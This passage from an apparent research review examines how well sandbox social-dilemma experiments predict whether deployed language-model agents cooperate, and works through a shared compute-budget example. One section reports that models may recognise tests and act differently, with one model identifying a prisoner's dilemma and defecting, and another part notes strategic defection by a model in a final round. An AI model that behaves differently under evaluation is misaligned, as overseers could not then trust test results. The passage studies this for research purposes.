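Customers and service agents mostly want the same outcome, so these studies do not show how large the error would be in a social dilemma. But they give a reason to doubt experiments that use a language model in place of a human partner. A simulated partner that rarely gets angry would lead researchers to underestimate the need for a forgiving strategy and the risk of a careless one.

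Errors from different stages of a test can also compound. Caban gives the example of a test that keeps 70 per cent of the valid signal when someone writes the tasks, 80 per cent when a model simulates the users and 75 per cent when a judge scores the results, which leaves 42 per cent overall. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb and could not estimate the judging stage for any of the benchmarks examined, so the figure is only illustrative.

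### The case against toy games

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a post by Cecilia Elena Tilli, argues that more prisoner's dilemma experiments are unlikely to help. Simple games leave out too much to support predictions about complex settings, while complex simulations make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Current models also react strongly to wording unrelated to the incentives, and their training data probably includes discussions of the classic games. The post also describes current agents as not very strategic. If an agent cooperates because it failed to notice that it could gain by defecting, a more capable successor may defect.

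Later evidence on the charge of strategic incompetence is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro suddenly defected in the last round of Affonso's games, which is hard to explain without some strategy, but the models that Huynh and colleagues tested seldom played a best response. The argument about successors remains strong either way, because a cooperation rate alone does not show why an agent cooperated.

### Whether models recognise a test

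Tilli's remaining objection is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The post cites five papers on this from 2024 and 2025, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. According to the post, the risk is especially high in simulations that look nothing like an agent's normal work, and a prompt that offers points for choosing J or F fits that description.

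Sandbox results might overstate or understate how much deployed models cooperate. A model that suspects a safety test might cooperate more than it would in use. A model that recognises a textbook game, which can happen even with neutral labels, might instead give the textbook answer. Gemini 3 Flash did this in *CoopEval* when it identified the prisoner's dilemma and defected.

Disguising the whole situation made takeovers by aggressive strategies more common for both Gemini models in Zúñiga Bolívar's tournaments. New wording changes more than how recognisable a test is, so this result does not isolate the effect of recognition. Researchers could isolate it better by asking the model, in a separate call, whether it believes it is being tested, and comparing its moves in prompts it does and does not recognise as tests.

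### Studying properties, or comparing mechanisms

Tilli proposes studying the properties of agents instead of staging whole dilemmas. Researchers would establish how a property affects the outcome of interactions, then measure how far a given agent has it. The post lists properties in five groups:

- basic motives, such as altruism, spite and the weight given to future rewards
- understanding of itself and others, such as judging who is trustworthy
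- communication and commitment, such as keeping promises at a cost
- norms, such as willingness to sanction those who break them
- strategy, such as pursuing goals consistently and resisting exploitation

A single property can be tested in many tasks, including some so similar to ordinary work that they are hard to recognise as tests. But a property may not be stable enough for one measurement to be reliable. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, Claude's honesty varied so much from game to game that a single trustworthiness score would have been misleading. The post acknowledges that properties can depend on which other agents are present, and that defining a property poorly could undermine the results. It would still use simulated dilemmas to check predictions based on properties.

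*CoopEval* suggests that comparisons between mechanisms for sustaining cooperation may carry over to deployed systems better than cooperation rates do. A prompt that makes a model unusually generous may do so under every mechanism and leave the ranking unchanged. Repetition ranked above reputation in all four games, and contracts ranked first in three. A designer choosing between mechanisms needs the ranking more than the exact rates.

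The order still depends on conditions that the sandbox guarantees. Contracts in *CoopEval* enforced themselves. Take the contract described earlier, under which a defector pays the other player 2 points, and suppose that the payment happens only with probability *d*, because someone first has to detect the breach. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 3 − 2*d* on average, compared with 2 for cooperating, so the contract deters defection only if

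$$3 - 2d \le 2, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad d \ge 0.5 .$$

The finding that contracts work best thus becomes a question that an operator can investigate: how often would anyone notice a breach?

### A worked example: sharing a computing budget

Suppose a company runs six agents, each with 40 hours of computing time a week. All of them rely on a search index that takes 120 hours to rebuild. If together they haven't contributed that much by Friday, the index may fail, which would make their remaining hours worthless. This is the collective-risk game in another form. In the sandbox version, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed its fair share at every level of risk and always reached the target. The company might conclude that it can leave six such agents to maintain the index.

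The rewards differ from those in the original game, where players had no personal goal, because each of these agents has a user waiting for results. When Gemini was given a personal goal in the game, it almost stopped contributing at zero risk, though it still contributed its share at the positive risks reported. Contributing to a rebuild may also be the wrong choice if the index would rarely fail without one.

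The world's response matters even more, because an exact fair share leaves no margin. Six agents that each make ten payments of 2 hours need all 60 to arrive. If each payment independently fails 1 per cent of the time and nobody notices, the group reaches its target with probability

$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55 .$$

A group that always succeeded in the sandbox would succeed only slightly more than half the time. A group that made 63 such payments could lose three and would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, so the small excess that looks wasteful in the game would be useful here. Partners add to the risk, since a single Qwen player made most Gemini groups fail in the game.

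Agents in a deployed system would also see different information and have different actions available. The original prompt hinted at an equal split, which a real scheduler would not do. One agent may need 5 hours for its own work and another 40, so it is unclear what a fair share is. Agents may also be able to reserve hours and release them later, which the game did not allow.

Before relying on the finding, the company would need to measure again:

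- how much each agent gives under its real instructions, at several levels of risk including zero
- whether agents notice a failed payment and make up the shortfall
- whether they stop giving once the rebuild has its 120 hours
- what they do when the record of payments is late or incomplete, or when their workloads are unequal
- how the group performs with the models that other teams actually use, and again after any change of model or prompt
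- whether users still get their own work done on time

Some of these measurements may be unnecessary. If each agent should contribute 20 hours, the scheduler can deduct them automatically, and the index no longer depends on how much the agents choose to give.
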